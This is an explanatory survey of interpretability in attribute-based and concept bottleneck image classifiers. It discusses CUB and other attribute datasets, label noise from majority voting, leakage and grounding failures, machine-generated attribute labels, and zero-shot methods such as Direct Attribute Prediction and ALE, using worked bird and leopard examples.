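# Interpretability of attribute-based and concept bottleneck image classifiers

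## How attributes lead to a class, and what a reviewer can check

An attribute-based image classifier first scores a picture for a list of visible, nameable properties, such as "blue belly" or "cone-shaped beak", and then works out the picture's class from those scores. Most image classifiers are neural networks that go from pixels to a class, such as "blue grosbeak", without computing any named properties along the way. Researchers add the attribute step so that a classifier can recognise a class from a description when nobody has collected pictures of it, and so that a person can read, question and correct the scores.

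In an invented example, a classifier scores a photograph of a small blue bird on a fence for three attributes, where 0 means absent and 1 means present. It gives 0.96 for "blue belly", 0.91 for "cone-shaped beak" and 0.88 for "rusty wing bars". It also stores a description of each species in terms of these attributes. A blue grosbeak has all three, so its description is (1, 1, 1). An indigo bunting lacks the bars, so its description is (1, 1, 0). A simple rule picks the species whose description is closest to the scores. Adding up the differences gives 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.25 for the grosbeak and 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.88 = 1.01 for the bunting, so the answer is "blue grosbeak". If a birdwatcher sees that the "bars" are only shadows from the fence and changes the third score to 0, the sums become 1.13 for the grosbeak and 0.13 for the bunting, and the answer changes to "indigo bunting".

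In that calculation, the properties are *attributes* and the numbers are *attribute scores*. The row of values that describes a whole species is its *attribute signature*. The *label predictor* turns scores into a class. Here it is a sum of differences, but more often it is a trained set of weights. An *intervention* replaces a score with a corrected value and recomputes the class. The scores come from *features*, the hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from the pixels. Features contain a lot of information about the picture, but they have no names and a person cannot read them. Many classifiers compare features with a *prototype*, a row of numbers that stands for a class, an attribute or a part of an image. The closer the features are to the prototype, the higher the score.

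Signatures make *zero-shot classification* possible, which means recognising classes without any labelled training images of them. *Zero-Shot Learning* (Xian, Lampert and colleagues, 2017) describes attributes as "shared and nameable visual properties of objects". Because classes share attributes, a network can learn to score "rusty wing bars" from species it has pictures of and apply the score to a species it has only a signature for. Generalised zero-shot classification is a stricter test that keeps the familiar classes among the possible answers, so the classifier must also avoid mistaking a new species for a familiar one. *Few-shot classification* allows a handful of labelled pictures per new class. For example, "5-way 1-shot" means five candidate classes with one picture each. A common method averages the features of these pictures into a prototype for each class.

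### From face traits to concept bottlenecks

Two groups published the two-step design in 2009, for different purposes. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) addressed a shortage of labelled images, which people had collected for very few of the world's tens of thousands of object classes. Its system learned attributes in advance and then detected new animal classes from human-written descriptions, without further training.

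In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for traits such as "mustache" and "eyeglasses", then used a final classifier to compare the scores of two photographs and decide whether they showed the same person. This cut the error rate on the benchmark then in use by about 24% compared with the best earlier method. Accuracy on individual traits ranged from 95.5% for "color photo" to 64.5% for "wavy hair". Kumar and colleagues also noted that many cues to a person's identity can't be described concisely, so even this early system supplemented its named traits with classifiers that scored how much a region of a face resembled the same region on one of 60 reference people. Traits and resemblances together cut the error by about 32%.

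Neural networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon overtook these systems in accuracy, and attributes survived mostly where training images were scarce. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the design for ordinary classification in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and gave it its present name. The "bottleneck" is the requirement that information from the image reach the class only through the scores for attributes, which this literature calls "concepts". On 200 bird species, their most accurate version misclassified 19.9% of test images, against 17.5% for a comparable network without attributes. This small gap suggested that a model might be made readable without losing much accuracy.

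The field then grew quickly. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers, two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. The growth came partly because people no longer had to label the attributes of the training images. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) credits this change to networks that match images with text, above all CLIP. As early as 2021, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reported that the attributes in concept bottleneck models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image.

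### The image collections

Much of the evidence about these classifiers rests on three collections, and they differ in what they allow anyone to test.

The most important dataset is CUB-200-2011, usually called CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species from Flickr. They took 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds and sorted them into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Paid online workers labelled the attributes in each image. Five workers per image also marked the positions of 15 body parts, and the median of their clicks for each part became its official location. Koh and colleagues later cut the 312 attributes to 112 and used majority vote to give all birds of a species the same labels. Most work on concept bottleneck models has used that version. Its *class-level*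 labels contain errors, as do the original *instance-level* labels, which were assigned to each photograph separately.

The SUN Attribute Database covers scenes instead of objects. *The SUN Attribute Database* (Patterson, Xu and colleagues, 2014) used crowdsourced studies to arrive at 102 attributes for materials, surfaces, lighting, spatial layout and affordances (what a person could do in the place). It counted 707 scene categories, while the zero-shot literature works with 717. Animals with Attributes, collected by Lampert and colleagues, has over 30,000 pictures of 50 animals. Its 85 attributes come from an older psychological table of how strongly people associate each property with each animal. Nobody looked at the individual pictures to fill in that table. Xian and colleagues replaced the photographs in a second version because the originals had no public licence and other researchers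 could get only precomputed features. *Recent Advances in Zero-shot Recognition* (2017) reports 37,322 images in the new version.

The usual zero-shot tests hold back some classes from training, in the numbers that *Boosting Zero-shot Learning via Contrastive Optimization of Attribute Representations* (2022) lists:

| Collection | Images | Classes | Attributes | Classes held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
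| CUB-200-2011 | 11,788 | 200 bird species | 312 | 50 |
| SUN | 14,340 | 717 scene types | 102 | 72 |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 37,322 | 50 animals | 85 | 10 |

Only CUB has a species, a row of attribute labels and a map of body parts for every photograph. Wah and colleagues called the lack of location information in the animal collection an obstacle, since an attribute like "blue belly" belongs to a particular place on the body. Scene attributes often have no clear location. For example, no single patch of a photograph shows that a room is suitable for eating in. As a result, much of what researchers know about the trustworthiness of attribute scores comes from bird photographs.

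Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that the collection's photographs overlap with ImageNet, the large image set on which many networks are first trained. A network may therefore have already been trained on some of the test photographs. The problem is more serious for zero-shot claims, because Xian and colleagues count any earlier training on the held-back classes as a breach of the zero-shot premise, even when it served only to produce the features.

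### Three questions about the displayed scores

A row of attribute scores beside a class looks like an explanation. Whether it is one depends on the answers to three separate questions:

1. Did the class follow from the displayed scores alone?
2. Does each score measure the attribute it is named for?
3. Did the score come from the part of the image where that attribute is visible?

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two failures: the class depends on information that the attributes do not express, or the scores rest on visual evidence that a person would not accept. Three questions are more useful than two because different tests catch the different faults, and a classifier can fail any one question while passing the others. A reviewer cannot detect these faults from accuracy, as the blue birds can show.

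Suppose a classifier names the right species in 95 of 100 photographs and prints its attribute scores under each. To reach that accuracy, its designers added a *side channel*, a connection that carries unnamed features straight to the label predictor. The scores for a photograph of a blue grosbeak are correct, but the classifier still predicts "blue grosbeak" when all of them are set to 0, so they played little part in the decision. A reviewer can detect this by changing the scores and checking whether the predicted class changes. A reviewer can also fit a *probe*, a simple classifier that receives only the frozen scores, and measure how often its prediction matches the model's.

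Without the side channel and the attribute "rusty wing bars", grosbeak and bunting have the same signature, (1, 1), and nobody could tell them apart from the two remaining attributes. The classifier still can, because it has learned to score "cone-shaped beak" near 0.99 for grosbeaks and near 0.93 for buntings, and the label predictor has learned a threshold of 0.96. A reader sees "cone-shaped beak: yes" both times. The score may now measure beak size, since a grosbeak's beak is much heavier, or it may simply encode the species. Class information that attribute scores carry beyond the attributes themselves is usually called *leakage*. Checking the scores against yes-or-no labels will not detect it, because 0.99 and 0.93 both count as yes. A tester has to compare how much information about the species a probe can extract from the scores with how much the attributes themselves could provide.

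The last fault can survive even when a score agrees with the label in every photograph. Suppose "rusty wing bars" is put back. Every grosbeak in the training pictures has both the bars and the same thick-beaked head, so a network can compute the wing-bar score from the head. The score will be right as long as the two occur together, but it lacks *grounding*, meaning that it does not depend on the region where a person would see the attribute. Koh and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can have high attribute accuracy on a skewed set of test pictures. A reviewer can check grounding directly by blurring the wing and seeing whether the score falls.

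In models trained on CUB, Saralajew and colleagues found that the displayed scores could not account for some classes, that some scores held more information about the species than the attribute labels do, and that some wing and tail scores came from the bird's head.

All three questions are about the model, not the world outside it. An attribute need not cause the class, or even define it. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling in a knee might accompany arthritis without causing it, and a model could still properly use it to predict arthritis. A reviewer needs to establish that the model did use the swelling, and that the number labelled "swelling" was based on swelling in the image.

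### What the answers are for

Knab and colleagues list three benefits of concept bottleneck models: explanation, intervention and debugging. For a reviewer, these mean accepting a decision, correcting it, or discovering that the model has learned a shortcut. These three uses have different requirements for the scores.

Someone who only accepts or rejects decisions, such as a radiologist who sees a score for "joint space narrowing" next to a grade of severe arthritis, needs the grade to depend on that score and the score to measure the attribute it names. Poor grounding may do little harm on typical images, but it does harm on unusual ones, such as a bird with odd plumage or a wing hidden behind a branch, which are the images people most want to review.

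Correction is more demanding. Koh and colleagues observe that nobody can cleanly change a single attribute in a model with a side channel, because the side channel may carry information about the same attribute. Worse, leakage can make a true correction produce a wrong answer. In the example above, a birdwatcher sees that a bunting has a cone-shaped beak and raises the score for that attribute from 0.93 to 1. The new score passes the threshold of 0.96, so the model classifies the bunting as a grosbeak. Saralajew and colleagues make the general point that the label predictor learned how to interpret a score from the model's own scores, so a person who corrects the score after inspecting the beak may be giving the predictor information about the species.

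A shortcut is a pattern, such as a background, that goes with a class in the training pictures but not elsewhere. To test for background shortcuts, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene. Each species had one type of place during training, and the places were reshuffled for the test. An ordinary network got 62.7% of the test birds wrong, while three versions of the concept bottleneck model got between 48% and 50% wrong. They attribute the improvement to species sharing attributes: many species have black wings, so no single background goes with "black wing". The advantage is only partial, because the same three versions got just 20% to 24% wrong on the original photographs, and their attribute errors rose from about 3% on those photographs to about 7% on the pasted birds. Some of the rise may be because pasted birds are harder to recognise, but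 the background probably influenced the attribute scores too. A reviewer could not have detected this from the scores, since a 0.9 for "black wing" looks the same whether it came from the wing or from the trees behind it.

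## Attribute labels and their errors

A network learns the attribute "black wing" from photographs that people have labelled "black wing", so its attribute score partly reflects mistakes in those labels. Labelling mistakes also distort the usual check on the score, because researchers tend to test it against labels from the same source.

### From 3.7 million answers to 112 attributes

Paid workers labelled the attributes in CUB by answering questions about each photograph, such as the bird's belly colour and beak shape. They rated each answer 1 ("not visible"), 2 ("guessing"), 3 ("probably") or 4 ("definitely"). Their answers produced nearly 3.7 million yes-or-no labels. Only one worker judged each attribute in a photograph, and Koh and colleagues note that this person was not a bird expert. In their example, some workers call a belly red and others call it rufous, a reddish brown. Van Horn,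 Branson and colleagues (2015), who built a later bird collection with volunteer enthusiasts, found the volunteers significantly more accurate than workers from the paid service that CUB used.

Koh and colleagues used their majority vote to reduce this noise. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got it. They then dropped any attribute that fewer than 10 species had after the vote, because a network would see too few positive examples to learn it. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defends the vote by arguing that the original labels are "too noisy", and reports that voting improves overall performance.

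Majority voting works against random errors. If one worker in five misjudges a crow's wings, the majority over 60 photographs will still almost certainly be right. Voting works less well when workers split their answers between similar options. If 45% choose "red belly" and 40% choose "rufous belly", neither has a majority, and the species gets no belly colour label.

Dropping rare attributes also loses information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) lists the 112 attributes that remain. They include no red on any part of the bird, and blue only on the forehead and crown, so attributes such as "blue belly" are missing.

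*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses this reduced version. By contrast, radiologists assessed each of the knee X-rays on which Koh and colleagues tested their other models, so two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different attributes.

Even those labels are not fully independent of the class. For most attributes, the radiologists only assessed patients who had reached a certain arthritis grade in at least one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zero for everyone else. A zero can therefore mean either that a radiologist found nothing or that the patient was not assessed because their grades were too low.

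### Where the two kinds of label disagree

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much the vote changed the labels by comparing each worker's original answer with the label for the whole species, for every photograph and each of the 112 attributes. The two agreed on about 82% of these photograph-attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers had marked "definitely" discarded roughly half of the pairs but raised agreement only to about 84%, so doubtful answers explain little of the disagreement.

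Most attributes are absent from most birds, so an agreement of 82% is only slightly better than answering "no" every time. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) report in *Concepts Worth Having* that only about 20% of the CUB labels are positive, which means that answering "no" to everything would match about 80% of the species labels.

In 64–65% of the disagreements, the worker saw the attribute in the photograph but the species label is "no". Combining these figures gives a rough estimate that about 14% of the "no" labels and a third of the "yes" labels conflict with what the worker saw in a given photograph. The rate is higher for "yes" labels, even though they account for fewer of the disagreements, because there are far fewer "yes" labels overall.

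Saralajew and colleagues identify three causes:

- Some parts are hidden. A bird's legs may be behind a branch, but its label still includes the leg colour typical of the species. Agreement was lowest for attributes that are hard to see, such as tail features and fine details of shape.
- Voting removes real variation. Male blue grosbeaks are blue and females are brown. If 40 of 60 photographs show males, "brown breast" becomes false for the whole species, including the 20 photographs in which workers correctly saw a brown breast.
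- Workers make mistakes. In one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker had marked attributes of the body and tail as present.

Hidden parts can't be the main cause of the disagreements, because they should mostly produce a "yes" for the species and a "no" for the photograph, which is the less common kind. The more common kind, a "no" for the species and a "yes" for the photograph, must come from voting or from workers who marked things that were not there. This kind is at least as common among the "definitely" answers, so voting is probably the larger source, although a confident worker can still be wrong.

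Koh and colleagues acknowledged these exceptions, writing that birds of one species mostly share attributes, apart from differences of sex and age and parts that are out of view. This is a reasonable approximation for telling species apart, but the exceptions matter most to a reviewer who wants to know whether the score for "brown breast" describes the bird in the picture. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* adds that the vote can harm fairness. For example, if the classes were groups of people, a minority within each group would receive the majority's attributes.

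### Recognising the species and looking up its row

With class-level labels, a network can predict every attribute correctly without detecting any of them. It can recognise a blue grosbeak from any cue, such as the overall look of its head, and then output the 112 attribute values assigned to every photograph of that species. If it always recognises the species, its attribute accuracy is 100%, even for leg colour in photographs that don't show the legs.

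Attribute accuracy stays high even when the network often gets the species wrong, because similar species have similar rows. Suppose it names the right species in a fraction p of photographs, and that when it is wrong, the row it outputs matches the correct row on a fraction s of the attributes. Its attribute accuracy is then

p + (1 − p) × s.

In experiments by Saralajew and colleagues, a standard concept bottleneck model got 72.6% of species and 94.8% of attributes right. Pure lookup would produce the same accuracies if s, the share of attributes on which a wrongly predicted species matches the true one, were about 0.81. This condition is easy to meet, because two unrelated rows with 20% "yes" labels would match on about 68% of attributes by chance, and the species that a network confuses are usually much more alike than that. The model's attribute accuracy therefore gives no evidence against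 lookup, though it does not prove that the model used it.

A network that reported only what was visible would do worse on this test. Saralajew and colleagues estimate that it would score about 82%, the rate at which the workers' answers match the species labels, and conclude that any accuracy well above this must come from recognising the species. The estimate is probably somewhat too low, because some of the disagreement comes from workers' mistakes, which an accurate network would not repeat. But nobody knows how much higher it should be, since CUB has no second set of answers for each photograph.

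The team also trained the standard model on each kind of label and scored it against both:

| Labels used in training | Accuracy against species labels | Accuracy against per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Species labels | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Per-image labels | 84.1% | 80.0% |

The model trained on species labels scores more than 13 points lower when tested against per-image labels, which record what a worker saw in each photograph. Its score of 81.1% is almost exactly what it would get by always predicting the attributes listed for the correct species. The model trained on per-image labels matches the species labels better than the per-image ones, perhaps because training averages out individual workers' mistakes much as voting does. Saralajew and colleagues take the table as evidence that both sets of labels describe broadly the same attributes, and they recommend per-image labels for training.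 Those labels are noisier, but they can differ between two birds of the same species, so the network can learn to respond to those differences.

### How much the attributes reveal about the species

If a model chose the species from its attributes, its accuracy would depend on how well those attributes separate the species. To estimate this, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to name the species in each photograph using only the worker's 112 answers about it. Using the voted labels would have made the test pointless, because each species has its own row of labels and a classifier could memorise all 200 rows.

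A small neural network had the highest accuracy, 37.5%. Random guessing among 200 species would give 0.5%, so the answers carry a lot of information, but many published concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. A linear classifier and a set of decision trees did slightly worse than the network, which suggests that the labels limit accuracy more than the type of classifier does. Removing the answers marked "not visible" did not change the best score. Keeping only the "definitely" answers reduced accuracy to about 25%, so workers' less certain answers also helped to identify the species.

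Saralajew and colleagues call 37.5% the centre of a "reference band" and explicitly reject treating it as the most a model can legitimately achieve. One reason is that workers' mistakes make the answers less informative than the attributes themselves. If a network judged beak shape more reliably than a hurried non-expert, it could identify more species from the same 112 attributes. Another reason is that yes-or-no answers discard differences of degree. Two species may both have a yellow breast, one pale and one vivid, and a score between 0 and 1 can express that difference.

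The test's design adds two more reasons for caution. The standard training set has only about 24 photographs per species, which is few for learning how 112 noisy attribute labels relate to 200 species. The classifiers also couldn't use the 200 attributes that Koh and colleagues had dropped, and a rare attribute can be the one that identifies a species.

The gap between 37.5% and 70% is still a concern. Some of it may come from finer detail in the named attributes, and some from unrelated cues. Accuracy alone can't separate the two, so the team also probed the scores, limited how much of the image the network could use, and blurred parts of the birds.

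### Labels made by machines

Most image collections have no attribute labels, so many recent models get them from networks trained on images and text. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three methods. The first uses a network such as CLIP to compute how well an image matches a phrase like "yellow breast". The second gives the phrase to an object detector, such as Grounding DINO, which draws a box around any part of the image that matches it. The third asks a model that can answer in words, such as LLaVA, whether the image contains a yellow breast.

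A language model often writes the list of attributes too, which introduces errors before anyone has labelled an image. Debole and colleagues examined lists that earlier projects had generated for CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. They found "a loud, harsh cry", which no photograph can show, and entries unrelated to birds, such as "a trackpad or mouse" and one about the real name of the painter Grandma Moses.

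To test the labels separately from the lists, Debole and colleagues gave all three methods the attribute lists that came with the human labels. They used the datasets CUB, CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) and Shapes3d (computer-generated pictures of simple objects). In the table, precision is the share of a method's "yes" labels that match a human "yes", and recall is the share of human "yes" labels that the method found. Both are averaged over attributes.

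| Labelling method | Shapes3d: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The results on Shapes3d are surprisingly poor, given that its attributes are as simple as "red wall" and "cube shaped object". Debole and colleagues suspect that its artificial images differ too much from the photographs used to train these networks. However, the labels for real photographs of faces were not reliably good either.

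The high scores on CUB call for some caution. The template for questions to LLaVA has a slot for the name of the image's class. If that slot held the bird's species, the model could have answered using text about that species in its training data, without using the photograph. Debole and colleagues modelled the template on one from an earlier method that uses Grounding DINO, so the detector may have had similar help. If the human labels were the voted ones, as is usual with the 112-attribute version, knowing the species would be enough for a perfect score. CLIP had a different advantage because the team used some of the human labels to choose each attribute's cut-off between "yes" and "no", which would be impossible without such labels.

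All three labelling models are small by current standards. Debole and colleagues accept that larger models might do better, but left them out because of the computing power they require. The results are therefore a poor guide to the best labels a machine could produce today, but they do show that good labels on one collection do not guarantee good labels on another.

Poor attribute labels need not reduce the accuracy of the final class, so a developer who watches only that number may not notice them. In the experiments of *Concepts Worth Having*, a model trained on CLIP's labels scored 0.67 for species on CUB, close to the 0.69 of a model trained on all the human labels. For attributes it scored 0.48 against 0.86. (These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 when there are no errors.)

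### Repairing machine labels with a few human ones

*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had already found that CLIP scored attributes inaccurately in models that classified images well, and proposed adding human labels for a fraction of the images. *Concepts Worth Having* also starts from a few human labels, but discards the network's attribute predictions and keeps only its features. The idea is that a network may be wrong about whether a particular bird's breast is yellow and still give images of yellow-breasted birds similar features.

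The method spreads human labels from one image to its neighbours with a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that estimates an unknown value from known values nearby. It treats two images whose features lie a distance d apart as similar to the degree

α² × exp(−d² / 2ρ²),

where training sets the overall scale α and the reach ρ. An image close to several that people labelled "yellow breast" gets a high score for that attribute. An image far from all labelled ones gets an uncertain score, and the method uses this uncertainty to choose which attributes to ask people about next. A linear label predictor then learns the classes from the attribute scores.

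The team began with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until it had 340, about 7% of the CUB training set. It tried the method with features from CLIP and from DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels. The table gives F1 scores for attributes and also covers a fourth collection, of skin-lesion images.

| Source of attribute labels | CUB | CelebA | Shapes3d | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
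| All human labels, ordinary model | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 340 labelled images, ordinary model | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 340 labelled images, spread through CLIP features | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 340 labelled images, spread through DINOv3 features | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Machine labels only, best method | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

A Gaussian process trained on a few hundred labelled images outperformed the best machine-only method on every collection. Its confidence also matched its accuracy much more closely. The features explain part of this improvement, because on faces and skin lesions with DINOv3, a linear classifier trained on the same features did about as well as the Gaussian process.

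On CUB, the method with DINOv3 even outperformed the model that had all the human labels, but the lookup problem may explain this result. Photographs of the same species tend to lie close together in the features of a good image network. If every blue grosbeak has the same labels, copying them from the nearest labelled grosbeak gives a nearly perfect row, even if the features contain no information about the breast of the bird in question. The 340 labelled images amount to fewer than two per species, but copying can also work between closely related species because they share many of their labels. Testing against the workers' original answers would help show whether the method detects attributes or copies labels from similar birds. The results on faces are more informative because two people of the same gender, the class in that task, can differ in hair, glasses and every other attribute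 on the list. There the repaired labels reached 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the best machine-only method and 0.77 for full human labelling.

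## Zero-shot classification from attributes and text descriptions

A network trained on attribute labels can score properties such as "spots" and "long tail". To recognise a class with no training images, a classifier also needs a rule that combines those scores with the class's attribute signature. The oldest rule is simple enough for a reviewer to redo by hand. Later designs are usually more accurate, but most make it harder to trace how the attributes led to the predicted class.

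### Direct Attribute Prediction

Lampert and colleagues' 2009 method, Direct Attribute Prediction, has one detector per attribute, which estimates the probability that the attribute is present in an image. Each class has a fixed signature of 0s and 1s.

Write x for the image, a for a full row of attribute values, and aᶜ for the signature of class c. The probability of the class is a sum over all possible rows:

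p(c | x) = Σₐ p(c | a) × p(a | x).

The method assumes that every member of a class has exactly the attributes in its signature, so only the row aᶜ contributes to the sum. For that row, Bayes' rule gives p(c | aᶜ) = p(c) / p(aᶜ). The method also treats the attributes as independent, so the probability of a row is the product of the probabilities of its entries. If all candidate classes are equally common, p(c) makes no difference to the comparison, and the method picks the class with the largest value of

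∏ₘ p(aₘᶜ | x) / p(aₘᶜ),

where m runs over the attributes. The numerator is the probability, according to the detector, of the value in the signature. The denominator is the base rate of that value, usually the share of training classes that have it.

In an invented example, the two unseen classes are leopard and giant panda, and a photograph shows a leopard whose tail is mostly behind a tree. Both animals are furry, but only the leopard has spots and a long tail.

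| Attribute | Detector output | Base rate | Factor for leopard | Factor for panda | Leopard ÷ panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 | 1 |
| Spots | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 16 |
| Long tail | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 | 0.43 |
| Product | | | 3.6 | 0.525 | 6.9 |

The method picks the leopard because the spots favour it by 16 to 1, while the tail score favours the panda by a little over 2 to 1 (last column). Fur has no effect on this choice, however confident its detector is, because both animals have it.

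A reviewer who notices the tree can replace the tail score with its base rate of 0.5. Both tail factors then become 1, so the attribute no longer affects the decision. However, one inaccurate score can distort the result. If the photograph were blurred and the spots detector gave 0.01, that score alone would favour the panda by about 25 to 1, and a score of exactly 0 would rule out the leopard whatever the other detectors gave.

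The formula computes the class from the displayed scores alone, and it can't learn a hidden code in them, such as the 0.96 threshold for "cone-shaped beak" in the earlier example. Looking up the right row is also harder because the network wasn't trained on pictures of the new class, although it can still recognise a similar familiar animal and output that animal's attributes. The main doubt is whether the detectors measure the attributes they are named for.

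### Unreliable and correlated detectors

*Zero-Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (Jayaraman and Grauman, 2014) tested Direct Attribute Prediction on three datasets. The method made no mistakes when given artificial attribute scores that exactly matched the classes' attribute signatures. With scores from real detectors, it classified only 40.5% of animal images correctly among 10 classes. All of the errors therefore came from scores that differed from the signatures.

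Some researchers argue that attributes are often harder to learn than objects. If all the bears in the training pictures are brown and furry, a model can't learn from them whether "furry" refers to the color or the texture. Some words also describe things that look very different, as "bumpy" does for a road and a rash.

Their own method accounts for the detectors' errors when it learns to tell the classes apart. It trains decision trees on the signatures, and each branching point tests one attribute. If the "grey" detector responds to only 60% of grey things in a separate set of labelled images, the method sends 60% of the class "elephant" down the "grey" branch and 40% down the other. The trees avoid splitting on an attribute if its detector responds equally often to images with and without it, because that split would not help separate the classes.

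| Accuracy on unseen classes | Animals (10 classes) | Everyday objects (12) | Scenes (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Attribute Prediction | 40.5% | 18.1% | 52.5% |
| Trees that assume perfect detectors | 36.7% | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Trees that allow for detector errors | 43.0% | 26.0% | 56.2% |
| The same, with error rates from the test classes | 54.2% | 33.5% | 66.7% |

The last row is an upper bound that is unreachable in practice because it requires labelled pictures of the unseen classes. It is also the most useful row for an audit, because the large improvement over the row above means that detectors make different errors on new classes than on familiar ones. If a "spots" detector is right 90% of the time on familiar animals, it may still have a different accuracy on an unseen class such as leopards.

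Signatures can also be wrong about a particular photograph. Jayaraman and Grauman found that individual images often lacked attributes in their class's signature, for example when a photograph of a person didn't show the hands, while the reverse was uncommon. To imitate this, they trained on extra copies of the signatures with some of the 1s changed to 0s. Changing 15% of the 1s worked best for animals, and 30% for objects. For scenes, changing none worked best, perhaps because the angle of a photograph rarely hides attributes such as whether people can climb there. CUB's voted labels mostly err the other way, so a reviewer can't assume the direction of the errors.

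Correlated attributes can also make Direct Attribute Prediction count the same evidence twice. Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman (2014), in *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share*, warn that detectors tend to learn properties that merely accompany the attribute in the training images. Suppose the designers add the attribute "hunts", with a base rate of 0.4, and most of the hunters in the training images have spots. The new detector may learn to respond to spots and give 0.8 for the leopard. This multiplies the leopard's factor by 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 and the panda's by 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33, so the leopard's advantage grows from about 7 to 1 to about 41 to 1. A reviewer would see two independent reasons for the leopard, though both are based on the same spots.

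To counter this, Jayaraman and colleagues trained all the detectors together, encouraging those for related attributes to use the same image features and those for unrelated attributes to use different ones. The detectors for "brown" and "furry" would then tend to rely on different features, even if the two attributes always occur together in the training images. The resulting detectors worked better on unseen classes than earlier ones. This is good evidence that the earlier detectors had relied on accompanying properties, because attributes that always occur together in training can occur separately in a new class.

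### Learning how well an image fits a signature

Direct Attribute Prediction trains its detectors to predict attributes, which may not be the best way to predict classes. *Label-Embedding for Attribute-Based Classification* (Akata, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) removed the separate detectors. Its model, Attribute Label Embedding (ALE), computes a single compatibility score for an image and a class signature, and is trained to score the correct class above the others. ALE outperformed Direct Attribute Prediction on images of animals and birds.

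Let θ(x) be the image's features, φ(c) the signature of class c, and W a learned matrix with one row per feature and one column per attribute. The compatibility score is

F(x, c) = θ(x)ᵀ W φ(c).

Multiplying the features by the matrix first gives one number per attribute, sₘ(x) = Σ_d θ_d(x) W_dm, where d runs over the features. The score is then

F(x, c) = Σₘ φₘ(c) × sₘ(x).

Each attribute therefore still has its own term, and the terms add up exactly to the class score. To compare two classes, a reviewer multiplies each sₘ(x) by the difference between the two classes' signature values for that attribute. Attributes the classes share cancel out, as fur did for the leopard and the panda.

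However, sₘ(x) may not measure attribute m, because the model is trained only to rank the classes correctly. In the leopard example, the difference between the two class scores is s(spots) + s(long tail). If the spots value is 2.0 and the tail value is −0.5, the leopard scores higher by 1.5. If the two values are swapped, the difference is still 1.5, but a reviewer would conclude that the tail decided the prediction. Both models would fit a training set of only leopards and pandas equally well.

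Training on more classes reduces this ambiguity but rarely removes it. The animal collection has 40 training classes and 85 attributes. Comparing 40 classes fixes at most 39 independent combinations of the 85 values, so at least 46 independent combinations can change without affecting any comparison between training classes. These changes can still affect the unseen classes, whose signatures may combine the attributes in new ways. Training produces one set of values, but the ranking task does not require that set to match the attributes' meanings.

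*Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015), the later account of the model, reports better zero-shot accuracy than Direct Attribute Prediction "without losing attribute interpretability". The claim about interpretability is stronger than this derivation supports. The sum remains readable, but the meaning of each term needs a separate check, such as testing whether s(spots) is higher for images with spots than for images without them. The model can also adjust the signatures when it has labelled images of the classes. A reviewer then has to read the adjusted signature, because the one that people wrote no longer determines the class.

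### Prototypes with a location

*Attribute Prototype Network for Zero-Shot Learning* (2020) links each attribute score to a location in the image. An image encoder divides the image into a grid and computes features for each cell. A prototype module stores one learned prototype per attribute and compares it with every cell. The strongest match becomes the attribute score, and the matching cell shows where the score came from. Training moves the scores towards the values in the class signature, so nobody has to mark where the attributes are.

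A separate "base module" determines the class, not these scores. It averages the features over the whole image and compares the result with each class signature through a learned matrix, much as ALE does. The two modules share an encoder, so training the prototypes can improve the features that the base module uses. But correcting the score for "red crown" in the prototype module would not change the predicted class. The attribute map is therefore evidence about what the shared features contain, and only indirectly about why the model chose the class.

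*Attribute Prototype Network for Any-Shot Learning* (2022) extends the design to few-shot classification and adds a "zoom-in module", which crops the image to regions where the attribute prototypes respond strongly. The attribute maps then affect which pixels the classifier uses, but the classifier still processes the crop as unnamed features.

### Generating features for unseen classes

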